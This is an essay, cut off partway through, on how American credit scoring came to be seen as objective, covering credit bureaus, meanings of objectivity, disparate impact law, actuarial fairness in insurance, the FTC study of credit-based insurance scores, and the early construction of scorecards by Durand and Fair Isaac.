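# How credit scoring won its reputation for objectivity, and what that history predicts for AI

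## What a credit score is and what "objective" can mean

A credit score is a number that a lender or data company computes from recorded facts about a person, using a fixed rule. Lenders use it to rank people by how likely they are to repay. The best-known American example is the FICO score, named after Fair Isaac, the company that designed it. Scores affect who gets a mortgage, car loan or credit card, and at what interest rate. Their use has spread beyond lending, and *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) lists car insurers, landlords, utility companies and hospitals among the businesses that consult them.

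Between the 1940s and the 1990s, American lenders gradually replaced the judgment of credit managers, the employees who evaluated applicants, with scores. Over the same decades, lenders and regulators came to describe scores as objective and the older methods as subjective or "judgmental". "Objective" has several meanings here, and a score can be objective in one sense but not another.

### Lending before scores

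Americans bought and sold information about one another's reliability long before credit scores existed. History News Network's *Where Did Credit Reporting Come From*, which draws on an interview with the historian Josh Lauer, begins in 1841 with the Mercantile Agency, a firm that reported on businesspeople to merchants who might sell to them on credit. Correspondents around the country sent in each person's age, marital status, ethnic background and credit history, along with opinions of their moral character, and clerks in New York entered it all in a central ledger.

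Reporting on ordinary consumers developed later, when department stores and mail-order houses began selling on credit to people their owners had never met. In the 1870s and 1880s, according to Kiviat, merchants started sharing lists of customers who had not paid, and independent businessmen founded the first consumer credit bureaus. A bureau's agents asked around about a person's debts, drinking and gambling. The trade was still local in the 1960s, when the country had more than 2,000 bureaus that kept their files on paper and cards in filing cabinets.

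Credit managers in stores and banks interviewed applicants about their finances and private lives, and noted how they dressed and behaved. This was reasonable up to a point, because a person who can repay may still choose not to, so lenders want to know about character as well as income. Lauer told Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) that managers tried to infer whether an applicant was organized, mature and responsible. A manager could turn someone away on a suspicion of alcoholism, or because of race, sex or marital status. Some lenders would not lend to a married woman without her husband's permission.

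Much of what is known about this world comes from Lauer's research. Because no central archive of credit bureau history exists, he worked from corporate records, trade publications, instructional manuals and news articles, according to the University of New Hampshire's *A history of credit bureaus in America* (2017). These sources are probably better evidence of what the trade taught its managers than of what individual managers did.

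### A record and a rule

A credit score comes from applying a rule to a record. The definition in Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, covers the rule. It describes a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant" and aspects of the transaction (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). "Mechanically" means that two clerks who apply the rule to the same form will get the same number, whatever they think of the applicant. The rule usually comes from a statistical comparison of past loans that borrowers repaid with loans that they did not.

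People still decide which facts go into the rule, how high a score an applicant needs, and what the score should predict. Kiviat points out that since the mid-1990s lenders have increasingly used scores to predict how profitable a customer will be. This differs from predicting default, because a borrower who often pays late but never defaults can be very profitable. Lenders can also use judgment after the score is computed. Kiviat cites a 2007 study by Moulton of banks, credit unions and community lenders, whose staff often looked for the reasons behind a low or middling score and gave weight to signs of character such as punctuality and politeness.

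The record matters just as much, and the bureaus had to reshape it before scoring could spread. As they computerized in the 1960s and 1970s, they replaced descriptions with standard codes, such as 30, 60 or 90 days late for a payment. Early computers had little memory, so a bureau would keep the number of credit cards a person held and drop any remark about how responsible the person seemed. In 1968 the president of one computerized bureau told a congressional committee that his company had no use for "qualitative opinion". Scores looked impersonal partly because, before anyone applied a formula, the bureaus had already discarded information that someone would have had to interpret.

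### Four meanings of "objective"

The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison complained of a "hopelessly but interestingly confused" usage of the word objectivity. People apply it, as Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, observed, to empirical reliability, to correct procedure and to emotional detachment alike. In arguments about credit scores it is useful to separate four meanings:

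- *Rule-following*: the same facts always produce the same score, and nobody's opinion of the applicant enters the calculation.
- *Accuracy*: people with higher scores do in fact repay more often than people with lower ones.
- *Blindness*: the rule takes no account of forbidden information such as race or sex.
- *Equal results*: the scores do not put one group at a disadvantage to another.

Past lending practices show that a method can be objective in one of these senses and not in another. Some early lenders used tables of points that included race. In one example that Kiviat takes from the historian Louis Hyman, an applicant received 7 points for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and none for being Black. That lender's clerks were faithfully following a rule, but the rule was openly discriminatory. In the mortgage boom of the 2000s, lenders and investors relied on scores that had been legitimate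 credentials of loan quality, but the scores did not predict well how those mortgages would perform. A scoring rule stays accurate only as long as future borrowers behave like past ones. An experienced credit manager, by contrast, might have been accurate without following any rule that he could have written down.

The hardest case for a lender to recognize is a score that has rule-following, accuracy and blindness but not equal results. In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications each from groups A and B. Its only rule is to approve applicants who have paid no bills late in the past two years and refuse everyone else. It never asks which group an applicant belongs to. Suppose also that we could see whether the refused applicants would have repaid a loan, which nobody can in real life.

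| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No late payment: approved | 800 | 500 |
| Approved applicants who default | 40 (5%) | 25 (5%) |
| Late payment: refused | 200 | 500 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 40 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 160 | 400 |

The lender applies a fixed rule that ignores group membership. The rule is accurate, since late payers default four times as often as the others, and it is equally accurate for both groups. Yet the lender approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. A gap remains even among people who would have repaid. The lender refuses 160 of the 920 such people in group A, or about 17%, and 400 of the 875 in group B, or about 46%.

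People can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether anything is wrong with this rule. A defender can say that group B does default more often overall (12.5% against 8%) and that the lender has merely responded to a real difference in risk. A critic can ask why group B has more late payments to begin with. Kiviat's answer for the United States is that a good record is harder to keep for people with insecure work, no wealthy relatives to turn to in an emergency, and a history of being targeted with predatory loans, and that minorities face these conditions more often. Real credit scores also differ by group. According to Federal Reserve figures for 2007, 52% of Black Americans were in the lowest fifth of scores, compared with 16% of white Americans.

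Another weakness of blindness is that permitted facts can carry information about forbidden ones. Such facts are called *proxies*. Where neighborhoods are segregated, a lender can learn a good deal about an applicant's probable race from their postal code. Removing race from the form leaves that information in place, and it is hard to find in a formula with many variables.

### Mechanical objectivity

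The history of rule-following explains why people can admire a procedure before they know how well it works. Daston and Galison use the term *mechanical objectivity* for the ideal of keeping personal judgment out of a result by leaving the work to a machine or a fixed procedure. They trace it through scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books from which anatomists or botanists learned what a typical specimen looked like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers were proud of their judgment and considered choosing the typical skeleton or the ideal plant the essence of their job. From the middle of the nineteenth century, their successors began to see this selection as a temptation to resist, and they turned to photographs and self-recording instruments for what Daston and Galison call "freedom from will".

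Daston and Galison argue, in a passage that the University of Virginia reproduces online, that photography appealed mainly because the camera seemed to remove human agency, which mattered more than likeness. Early photographs had no color, and many paintings looked more like their subjects. Daston and Galison's later book, *Objectivity* (2007), treats objectivity as one scientific ideal among several, alongside truth to nature and trained judgment. In those terms, the credit manager stood for trained judgment and the score for mechanical objectivity. Showing that the score was more objective in this sense did not show that it predicted repayment better than the manager did.

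The scientists Daston and Galison describe distrusted themselves and restrained their own judgment as a matter of conscience. Few credit managers seem to have felt that way. Many were reluctant to give up assessing character, and the pressure to do so came from elsewhere.

### Porter's argument about distrust

The central argument of *Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian of science Theodore Porter, is that officials and professionals adopt numerical rules when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to insist on using their own judgment. Porter's *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) uses American accountants as an example. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading accountants maintained that figures alone were often misleading and that investors would do better to rely on professional judgment. Regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that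 investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants largely lost, and the profession set up its own standards board to keep a government agency from dictating everything.

His other main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law allowed a flood-control project to go ahead only if the Corps found that its benefits would exceed its costs. At first this changed little, since the congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not look closely at the calculations. Then electric utilities and railroads, which stood to lose business, sent representatives to the hearings and made the engineers explain their sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. The Corps also fought for more than a decade with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over a dam that both wanted to build on the Kings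 River in California. The two agencies counted benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. Uniform methods of cost-benefit analysis came out of disputes like these. Porter describes the resulting authority as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", meaning that people let the economists decide because they believed the economists were only following rules.

Porter thinks accountants still exercise judgment under such rules, behind the appearance of routine calculation. But he does not think discretion is always preferable. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, he considered a welfare office where a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. He said they may well favor people close to them, and that the arrangement is especially bad for anyone whom others see as different. A Black applicant or a married woman facing a credit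 manager in 1960 was in much the same position, which is a strong argument for a fixed rule, even a flawed one.

Porter's argument partly fits lending. Lenders largely ignored statistical scoring when it first appeared in the 1940s. They took much more interest in the 1970s, after Congress had outlawed credit discrimination. Kiviat concludes that the government's favorable view of scoring pushed lenders toward it as a way to deflect accusations, as Porter would lead one to expect. But lenders also had a simpler motive, because scoring was faster and cheaper. Demand for credit was surging, and in the early 1970s Bank of America needed about a week to decide on a single credit card application. Both pressures arrived at about the same time, so the dates alone cannot show which mattered more. Cost can explain why a lender would want scores, but Porter's argument better explains why lenders and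 regulators presented them as impartial.

### The legal words

American law has separate terms for two kinds of discrimination, which correspond roughly to blindness and equal results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency now responsible for Regulation B, defined both in a 2012 manual, *Consumer Laws and Regulations*. *Disparate treatment* means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or national origin, as the lender who gave 7 points for being white did. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough business reason. The lender in the invented example commits no disparate treatment, but the gap between 80% and 50% could raise a question of disparate impact. Whether federal credit law covers disparate impact is now in dispute. A rule that took effect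 on July 21, 2026 removed it from Regulation B after nearly fifty years, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. Civil rights and community groups have sued to overturn the change, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

The side with the *burden of proof* on a question must produce evidence and loses if the evidence falls short. The burden matters most when nobody has the evidence. Suppose a question about rent payments would predict default as well as the question about late bills, with a smaller gap between the groups, but no one has tested it. The lender keeps its rule if the refused applicants carry the burden, but must run the test or risk losing the case if it carries the burden itself. American courts have divided the burden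 between the two sides in several steps, and small changes in the division can decide who wins.

A reputation for objectivity could affect that division. Officials who already believe scores are neutral may expect critics to prove otherwise, while officials who distrust scores may expect lenders to justify them. The law could also create a reputation that scores have not yet earned. Kiviat's history has some of both. Bureaus and lenders were already separating "objective" data from opinion in the 1960s, and federal rules then gave the distinction legal force. In 2019, Kiviat also noticed that companies were defending scores built with machine learning by appealing to scientific rigor and objectivity. Did claims of neutrality change who had to prove what about credit scores, and is the same now happening with AI?

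## The insurance precedent: discrimination that counts as fair

Barry and Charpentier (2022) observe in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* that insurers were sorting people by statistics long before lenders were, so they ran into questions of fairness early. Defenders of credit scoring could later point to the insurers' answers. In 1972 a federal commission likened scoring to insurance underwriting, the step in which an insurer decides whom to cover and on what terms. Insurers call discrimination fair when a difference in price matches a difference in expected cost, and unfair when it does not.

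### From mutual aid to rate law

*Gendered Market Devices* (Krippner 2024) traces this vocabulary to the English friendly societies, clubs whose working-class members paid into a common fund and drew on it when they fell ill. Every member paid the same, which seemed reasonable only if they all had similar chances of needing help, so societies kept out older people and workers in dangerous trades such as mining. In 1697 Daniel Defoe advised founders to "sort the World into Parcels, Seaman with Seaman". Commercial insurers kept the idea of a group of equals, but each company insured many such groups. They also collected premiums in advance, so they had to predict losses and keep a reserve large enough to pay them. If the reserve has to reach a certain size, a discount for one customer means a higher bill for another.

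In 1899 New York prohibited life insurers from distinguishing between "individuals of the same class and equal expectation of life", and state insurance codes still contain versions of this rule. For car and home insurance, most states passed rate laws in the early twentieth century that prohibit "unfair discrimination". The state regulators' association defines this as price differences that "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". Kiviat quotes that definition in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), a study of car insurance, and adds that the laws grew out of efforts to stop insurers from ruining one another by undercutting prices. Regulators, actuaries and companies only gradually came to see pricing by cost as fair to customers too.

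To use a factor under this standard, an insurer needs loss records showing that customers with that factor cost more. It does not have to explain why, or show that the customers are to blame. A customer can argue that the statistics are wrong, but other objections have little force.

### Actuarial fairness as an argument

The case for pricing this way, which scholars call actuarial fairness, has four premises:

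1. An insurer must collect enough in premiums to pay the claims it expects.
2. The total is therefore fixed, and whatever one customer does not pay, others must.
3. Customers differ in the claims they are likely to make, and past records of similar people show by how much.
4. Nobody should have to pay for a risk that somebody else brings to the pool.

The conclusion is that each customer should pay their own expected cost. The first three premises are about arithmetic and evidence. The fourth is a moral claim, and anyone who thinks the point of insurance is for the lucky to help the unlucky will reject it.

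In an invented example, an insurer covers 2,000 drivers. An accident costs $10,000, and expenses and profit are left out.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of an accident in a year | 1% | 2% |
| Expected claims per driver | $100 | $200 |
| Premium if everyone pays the same | $150 | $150 |
| Actuarially fair premium | $100 | $200 |

At a single price, each driver in group A pays $50 more than their expected cost and each driver in group B pays $50 less, which insurers call a subsidy.

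Competition makes the single price hard to keep. If a rival offers group A a premium of $110 and they all leave, the first insurer collects $150,000 from group B and can expect to pay out $200,000. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) describes something similar in the early 1990s, when the car insurer Progressive used better predictions to find drivers whom other companies were overcharging and offered them a lower price. The threat of losing good customers explains why one insurer cannot give up classification on its own, but it is not an argument against a state rule that binds all insurers.

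### Who chooses the groups

Suppose half of the drivers in group B drive long distances and have a 3% chance of an accident, while the other half drive little and have a 1% chance. The group's average is still 2%. If the insurer starts recording mileage, the fair premium rises from $200 to $300 for the first half and falls to $100 for the second, though nobody has changed how they drive. The rule "pay your expected cost" therefore sets a price only after someone has decided whose records to average together.

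Insurers had trouble defining a class from the beginning. As Krippner points out, the New York statute required equal treatment within a class without saying what a class was. In 1955 a report for the regulators' association accepted that small and large life insurance policies could count as different classes, and companies soon created many more. One life insurance executive worried that they would end up with "as many classes" as there were individuals. That would defeat the purpose of insurance. It would also make prices unreliable, because an insurer needs many people in a class to predict its losses.

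Commercial motives influenced the choice too. Life insurers began to classify customers by sex only in the mid-1950s. To attract more women, they offered them a discount, which they could recover by charging higher rates on small policies, which women bought more often. An MIT Media Lab article citing the historian Caley Horan links the postwar growth of finer classification to competition for "good risks" and to a political climate in which sharing costs sounded socialist.

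Critics also object that a correlation does not make anyone responsible. In the example, 98 out of 100 drivers in group B will have no accident this year, yet they pay double because they belong to a group they may not have chosen. Defenders answer that one person has too few accidents for an insurer to measure their true risk, so every premium depends on other people's records. They add that dropping a factor leaves someone overpaying, in this case group A. These replies work well against anyone who wants purely individual prices. They are weaker against someone who wants to remove one particular factor, because every insurance class already contains people with different risks who pay the same.

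### Race-based life insurance

The life insurers Prudential and Metropolitan began charging Black customers more in 1881 and defended this by citing average death rates. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) describes the response, drawing on research by the historian Dan Bouk. In 1884 Julius Chappelle, a Black member of the Massachusetts legislature born in the South before the Civil War, proposed a bill to forbid the practice. Opponents cited mortality statistics. Chappelle and his allies argued that past deaths were a poor guide to what Black Americans could achieve given the chance, and the bill passed. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and New Jersey followed.

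Elsewhere, race-based rates lasted well into the twentieth century. Companies mostly gave them up between the late 1940s and the 1960s, as opinion and civil rights law turned against them. The racial gap in life expectancy had narrowed by then but not closed, so the rates would still have counted as fair discrimination by the insurers' own test. It is therefore hard to explain the change as a correction of bad statistics.

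### Sex, pensions and the Supreme Court

In the 1970s, civil rights and feminist activists attacked risk classification in general. Ochigame, following Horan, describes an advertising campaign in which the insurance industry promoted actuarial fairness to the public and presented classification as an objective technical matter that activists did not understand. By the early 1980s, the industry had defeated proposals for a federal law requiring equal insurance prices for men and women. Krippner's examples show that actuarial fairness was an idea older than the 1970s, but the campaign made it a political argument against civil rights law.

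In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not charge women more than men for the same monthly pension, even though women live longer on average. The employer, a public utility, had taken about 15% more from women's pay. Nobody disputed the average, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against any *individual* because of sex. Many women die younger than the average man, and they had paid extra for years of pension they would never receive. The utility argued that equal contributions would make men subsidize women. Justice John Paul Stevens replied for the majority that in group insurance the better risks always subsidize the poorer ones, as healthy workers do for sick ones, and that nobody had thought this unfair. The Court left open the possibility that an employer could give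 men and women equal lump sums to buy pensions on the open market. It also refused to order refunds because it feared they would harm pension funds.

*Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) tested that opening. Arizona let its employees set aside part of their pay and take it at retirement as a monthly income from an insurance company. Men and women put in the same amounts, but every company the state had chosen paid women less per month. By five votes to four, the Court held that paying women less was as unlawful as charging them more. Although private insurers had drawn up the tables, Arizona was responsible because employees could choose only among the companies it had selected. The ruling applied only to later contributions.

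Both decisions rejected the fourth premise of the insurers' argument, but only for employers. Title VII did not cover companies that sold policies directly to customers. Krippner reports that the National Organization for Women's lawsuits against insurers in the 1980s and 1990s mostly failed. No federal statute regulated how insurers set rates in any line of business until the Affordable Care Act of 2010 ended different health insurance prices for men and women. California stopped car insurers from using sex to set rates in 2019, joining only a handful of other states. In most states in the mid-1980s, a car insurer could lawfully hold an applicant's sex against her, although a lender could not.

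### Credit scores in car insurance

In the early 1990s insurers found a factor other than race or sex, the customer's credit record. Fair Isaac began selling a credit-based score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. These scores use the same records as ordinary credit scores, such as late payments and debts close to the limit, but predict insurance claims instead of missed loan payments. By 2005 all fifteen of the largest car insurers, which together had 72% of the market, used them. In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to study the scores' effects, while the Federal Reserve took on the companion study of credit itself.

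The commission's economists obtained records of policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001 from five companies that together had 27% of the car insurance market in 2000. Insurers do not record race, so the economists added it using Social Security files, Hispanic surname matching and census data. They then divided drivers into ten equal groups by score and compared the cost of their claims. For damage to other people's property, the lowest tenth cost insurers nearly twice as much as the highest tenth, and 1.7 times as much after the economists had allowed for age, driving history and other standard factors. Most of the difference came from more frequent claims, since claim size hardly varied with score. Even so, the lowest tenth made only about 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars.

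Black and Hispanic drivers had much lower scores. Of the Black drivers, 26% were in the lowest tenth and 3% in the highest. The economists therefore asked whether scores predicted claims only by revealing race, and found that scores also predicted claims among drivers of the same race. Scores could still act partly as a proxy, so the economists estimated how much using them changed each group's predicted cost. They then repeated the estimate using score effects from a model that also included race, ethnicity and neighborhood income. The part of the change that disappeared in the second estimate was due to scores acting as a proxy.

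| Change in predicted cost when insurers use scores | Black drivers | Hispanic drivers | Non-Hispanic white drivers | Asian drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +10% | +4.2% | −1.6% | −4.9% |
| Score effects from the model with race, ethnicity and income | +8.9% | +3.5% | −1.4% | −4.8% |

The proxy effect thus accounted for 1.1 percentage points of the 10% increase for Black drivers. That figure measures blindness, in the sense used earlier, but not equal results. Most of the increase came from real differences in claims by score, but Black drivers would pay the whole 10% whatever the cause.

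Nobody could say why credit history predicts accidents. The economists thought that careful people might be careful with both money and cars, that money trouble might distract drivers or push them to claim for small damage, and that people with low scores might drive each car more. They could test only one explanation, that people with low scores spend less on maintenance. If that were the main reason, the link should nearly vanish for new cars, but it was only a little weaker. The lowest-scoring tenth cost 1.81 times as much as the highest-scoring tenth for the oldest cars and 1.68 times as much for the newest.

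### Data from the industry under study

The five companies had originally supplied their records for a study that insurance trade associations commissioned, and they chose whether to pass them on to the government. Consumer groups attacked the report for this. They also argued, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2007), that insurers could price by hair color if they didn't have to show a connection between a factor and losses.

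The commission released the report by four votes to one. In a concurring statement, Commissioner Jon Leibowitz (2007) called the results "no cause for celebration" because of the differences between racial groups. In her dissent, Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour (2007) distrusted the data. The commission can order companies to hand over information, and it had sent such orders to 99 oil companies for a study of gasoline prices, but it sent none to the insurers. High-risk drivers were probably underrepresented in the data, and the staff could not link records to particular companies.

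Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007) replied in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic* that the companies had given written assurances in March 2007, which could expose them to criminal liability if the data were false. Insurers without racial data could not easily have tailored their records to produce a result about race. A separate database of claims from most major insurers showed the same link between scores and losses. So did a study by Texas regulators, who had used their legal powers to get the data and whose work Harbour had recommended as a template. These checks make it hard to doubt that scores predict claims or that average scores differ by race. But the commissioners cited no similar check on the size of the proxy effect, which rests much more heavily on the volunteered data.

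Congress had also asked whether a different score could predict as well with smaller gaps between groups. The economists tried several designs and failed to find one, though they did not rule it out. Harbour summed this up as "we don't really know". Majoras and colleagues accepted the description and replied that it is very difficult to prove that something could not exist. Without an answer, insurers kept the scores they had, and the usual rate laws did not require them to look for a less harmful one.

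### Is prediction enough?

Prediction satisfied the rate laws more than it satisfied state officials. For *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, Kiviat reviewed more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from the debates over these scores, which included investigations in at least 17 states and five congressional hearings. Most policymakers started from actuarial fairness, but they kept asking why low scores predicted claims and how people had come to have low scores. Neither question matters to the actuarial argument, but both help determine who deserves to pay more. The officials also disliked that someone who fell behind on bills after a husband's death could have the same score as someone who did not bother to pay.

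Regulators therefore sought exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances" such as the death of a spouse or child, according to the sociology website The Society Pages. These exceptions help people whose misfortune an official can recognize, but they do little for people whose low scores come from years of insecure work, and they leave the racial gap mostly unchanged. Kiviat's evidence comes from public hearings, so it may miss motives that officials were unwilling to state publicly. Ordinary people seem to reason similarly, though. Kiviat's *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* reports a nationally representative survey in which Americans judged some kinds of data much less fair to use than others, even after learning that the data predicted insurance claims.

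Most of the laws that came out of these debates limit the use of credit scores but don't forbid it. By June 2006, 48 states had some rule on the subject, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Twenty-seven of them followed a 2002 model law or something close to it. Under that law, an insurer may not refuse a customer or raise a price *solely* because of credit information, and must explain any decision that goes against the customer. Only Hawaii, California and Massachusetts effectively kept credit history out of car insurance prices.

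The pattern appears to be much the same in 2026, with those three bans in place and most other states allowing credit information within limits. Washington's insurance commissioner tried to impose a temporary ban, but a state judge overturned it in 2022. A 2021 Colorado law instead requires insurers themselves to check whether outside consumer data, including credit scores, and the algorithms that use it discriminate unfairly by race and other protected characteristics. The state applied the law to life insurers first and to car insurers later.

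## How a scorecard was built and compared with loan officers

Insurers could price a risk because they kept records of past losses for each type of customer. David Durand of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research institute, studied whether lenders could do something similar for instalment loans, which borrowers repay in regular amounts. Durand wrote in *Appraisal of Results* (1941) that credit research should strive for the actuarial analysis used in insurance, but he doubted that lenders could ever collect the necessary tables.

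### Durand's good and bad loans

Durand asked lenders for a sample of loans that had gone well and about as many that had gone badly. Commercial banks alone sent him 1,468 good loans and 1,297 bad ones. He wanted similar numbers of each because bad loans are rare. A representative sample of 200 loans might contain only ten bad ones, too few to learn much about the people who default.

Durand (1941), in *How Risks Can Be Studied*, illustrates the method with a New England bank that supplied 100 loans of each kind. He sorted them by how many years the borrower had worked in the same occupation:

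| Years in occupation | Share of good loans | Share of bad loans | Bad ÷ good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 22.2% | 30.0% | 1.4 |
| 3 to 6 | 19.2% | 30.0% | 1.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.4 |
| 10 and over | 45.5% | 22.0% | 0.5 |

A ratio above 1 means that a group's loans went bad more often than average. The ratio for people with less than three years in their occupation was 1.4, so if 2% of all the bank's loans went bad, about 2.8% of the loans to this group would have (2% × 1.4).

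To compare one characteristic with another, Durand invented an "efficiency index". He took the percentage of bad loans that fell in the worse-than-average groups (78.0%) and subtracted the percentage of good loans in the same groups (54.5%), which gives 23.5 here. An index of 0 means the characteristic cannot separate good loans from bad, and 100 means it separates them perfectly. Most indexes in the study were below 20, and the highest was 46, for the size of the down payment on a new car.

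Some results contradicted what lenders believed. Women were better risks than men, which surprised several credit executives, and marital status showed no significant connection with repayment. In most of the cash loan samples, income made no difference. Durand also combined several characteristics into formulas that separated good loans from bad better than any single characteristic did. But he warned in *Summary of Findings* (1941) that the formulas would interest students of statistics more than credit executives. They left out character and past payment record, for which he had no data, and few people in the business could follow the mathematics. The samples also included only loans to people whom lenders had already approved, a flaw that later scorecards inherited.

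### From accounts to points

Willis's 1988 article, *Development and Interpretation of a Credit Risk Evaluation Instrument*, describes how a later developer built a scorecard for a medium-sized bank in the American mid-South. The bank drew 500 good and 500 bad loans at random. The developer built the scorecard from half of these loans and tested it on the other half.

Someone first had to decide what counted as a bad loan. Willis suggests that it might be one with a single payment over 90 days late, two over 60 or three over 30, and adds that the industry had no standard definition. The developer then checked whether each item on the application form was related to repayment. Of the 500 good loans, 351 had gone to people who owned or were buying their homes, compared with 286 of the 500 bad loans. A chi-square test put the probability of chance alone producing a gap that large below 0.5%,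 so the developer kept the housing item.

A small invented scorecard shows how counts become points. A lender samples 900 good and 900 bad accounts and keeps three characteristics.

| Answer | Good accounts | Bad accounts | Good ÷ bad | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns home | 600 | 300 | 2 | 40 |
| Rents | 300 | 600 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Has a bank account | 800 | 500 | 1.6 | 54 |
| No bank account | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 0 |
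| Over 10 years in job | 360 | 180 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 to 10 years in job | 360 | 360 | 1 | 20 |
| Under 2 years in job | 180 | 360 | 0.5 | 0 |

If 16 accounts go well for every one that goes bad across all the lender's business, the starting odds of repayment are 16 to 1. Each of an applicant's answers multiplies those odds by the ratio in the fourth column. For a homeowner with no bank account and five years in the same job, the odds are 16 × 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 8, or 8 to 1, which means one in nine such applicants (11%) defaults.

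A clerk in a shop could not be relied on to multiply, so the card turns multiplication into addition by means of logarithms. In this example, the developer awards 20 points for every doubling of the odds:

points = 20 × log₂(good ÷ bad)

Owning a home earns 20 points and renting −20. To avoid negative numbers, the developer adds a constant to each characteristic so that its worst answer is worth 0, so owning now earns 40 and renting 0. With these constants, the odds of repayment are 2^(score ÷ 20). The homeowner scores 40 + 0 + 20 = 60, which gives odds of 2³ = 8 to 1, the same as before. A renter with a bank account and twelve years in the job scores 94, which gives odds of about 26 to 1.

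Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the answers are independent, and usually they are not. People who have been in a job for ten years are more likely to own a home, so multiplying partly counts the same stability twice. Discriminant analysis deals with this by choosing all the weights at once, so that the weighted sum of answers puts the average good account as far as possible from the average bad one, relative to how widely scores vary within each group. Two answers that mostly repeat each other tend to share the weight. Willis obtained the points by multiplying each characteristic's weight by the ratio of good to bad loans for each answer. The finished card had nine characteristics, and paying off an earlier bank loan was worth the most, at 60 points.

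The cut-off is a business decision. If the invented lender earns $100 on a good account and loses $1,000 on a bad one, it needs odds of at least 10 to 1, which is a score of 67. It would refuse the homeowner at 60 and accept the renter at 94. Willis's bank could read the consequences of each cut-off from the loans it had held back:

| Cut-off | Good loans accepted | Bad loans accepted | Difference |
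|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 89% | 58% | 31 |
| 210 | 67% | 25% | 42 |
| 250 | 32% | 6% | 26 |

The largest difference, 42, is in effect Durand's efficiency index for the whole card. His first formula had reached 31, though on different borrowers. Even at the best cut-off, this bank would turn away a third of the people who would have repaid. Willis suggested refusing applicants below 170, accepting those at 240 or more, and leaving the rest to a loan supervisor. A decision that goes against the score is called an *override*.

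### The first commercial scorecards

According to *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007), academic writers usually begin the history of scoring with Durand, but it is unclear whether his study influenced any lender's system. Some firms developed their own methods. At the Chicago mail-order company Spiegel, Henry Wells designed a scoring system that was reportedly in use in the 1950s. Teams of women operated it with boxes of punch cards and 42-pound calculators.

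Bill Fair and Earl Isaac turned scoring into a product that any lender could buy. They had worked at the Stanford Research Institute in operations research, the application of mathematics to practical decisions, and founded their company in 1956. Their first scientific employee, Earl Follett, suggested applying operations research to credit. Fair and Isaac wrote to fifty of the largest consumer lenders and got one reply, from a St. Louis subsidiary of American Investment, the country's fourth-largest finance company. By 1958 Fair Isaac had installed one scoring table for the St. Louis area and another for Louisiana, whose borrowers it treated as a separate population. By 1969 seven regional tables covered American Investment's 800 offices.

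Fair Isaac first called its product an "odds quoter". It later settled on "scorecard", which described the card and the sum on it but not the prediction of default. Poon (2012), in *What Lenders See*, a history based largely on interviews with former employees, explains that conditions in lending offices shaped the design. Clerks made fewer mistakes with only ten to twelve questions, and Fair Isaac kept to about that number long after computers took over the arithmetic.

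### The work behind the card

A scorecard gave clerks a fixed rule to follow, but many people had used their judgment to produce it. A lender's records were handwritten ledger cards kept in branch offices. Fair Isaac's analysts, most of whom had or nearly had a doctorate, chose a few offices that the lender's managers considered typical. They decided what counted as a bad account and how long a loan had to run before they could call it good. Then they photographed the files page by page. Larry Rosenberger, who later became chief executive, made his first such trip in 1974, after 19 years in school.

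The photographs went to California, where Fair Isaac had to translate them into codes. In the late 1960s a large contract with the retailer Montgomery Ward, which later defended scoring before Congress, brought in more files than the office staff could handle. Fair Isaac hired local housewives to do the coding at home, and its roster eventually grew to about two hundred. They earned 7 to 20 cents a file and aimed to finish at least ten an hour. In each group of five, four women did the coding and the fifth checked it.

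The company regarded this as routine work, but the women told Poon that it required constant interpretation. Every lender recorded payments in its own way, and none stated plainly that a customer had been 30 days late three times. One of the women said, "You couldn't just copy it." Other women then punched the codes onto cards for the computer. Mechanical objectivity, in Daston and Galison's sense, therefore began only when the clerk used the finished scorecard. By then the points already reflected the analysts' definitions and the coders' interpretations.

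A custom system cost about $32,000 and was supposed to work only for the lender whose files it was built from, so an applicant could have a different score at each company.

### Why credit managers held back

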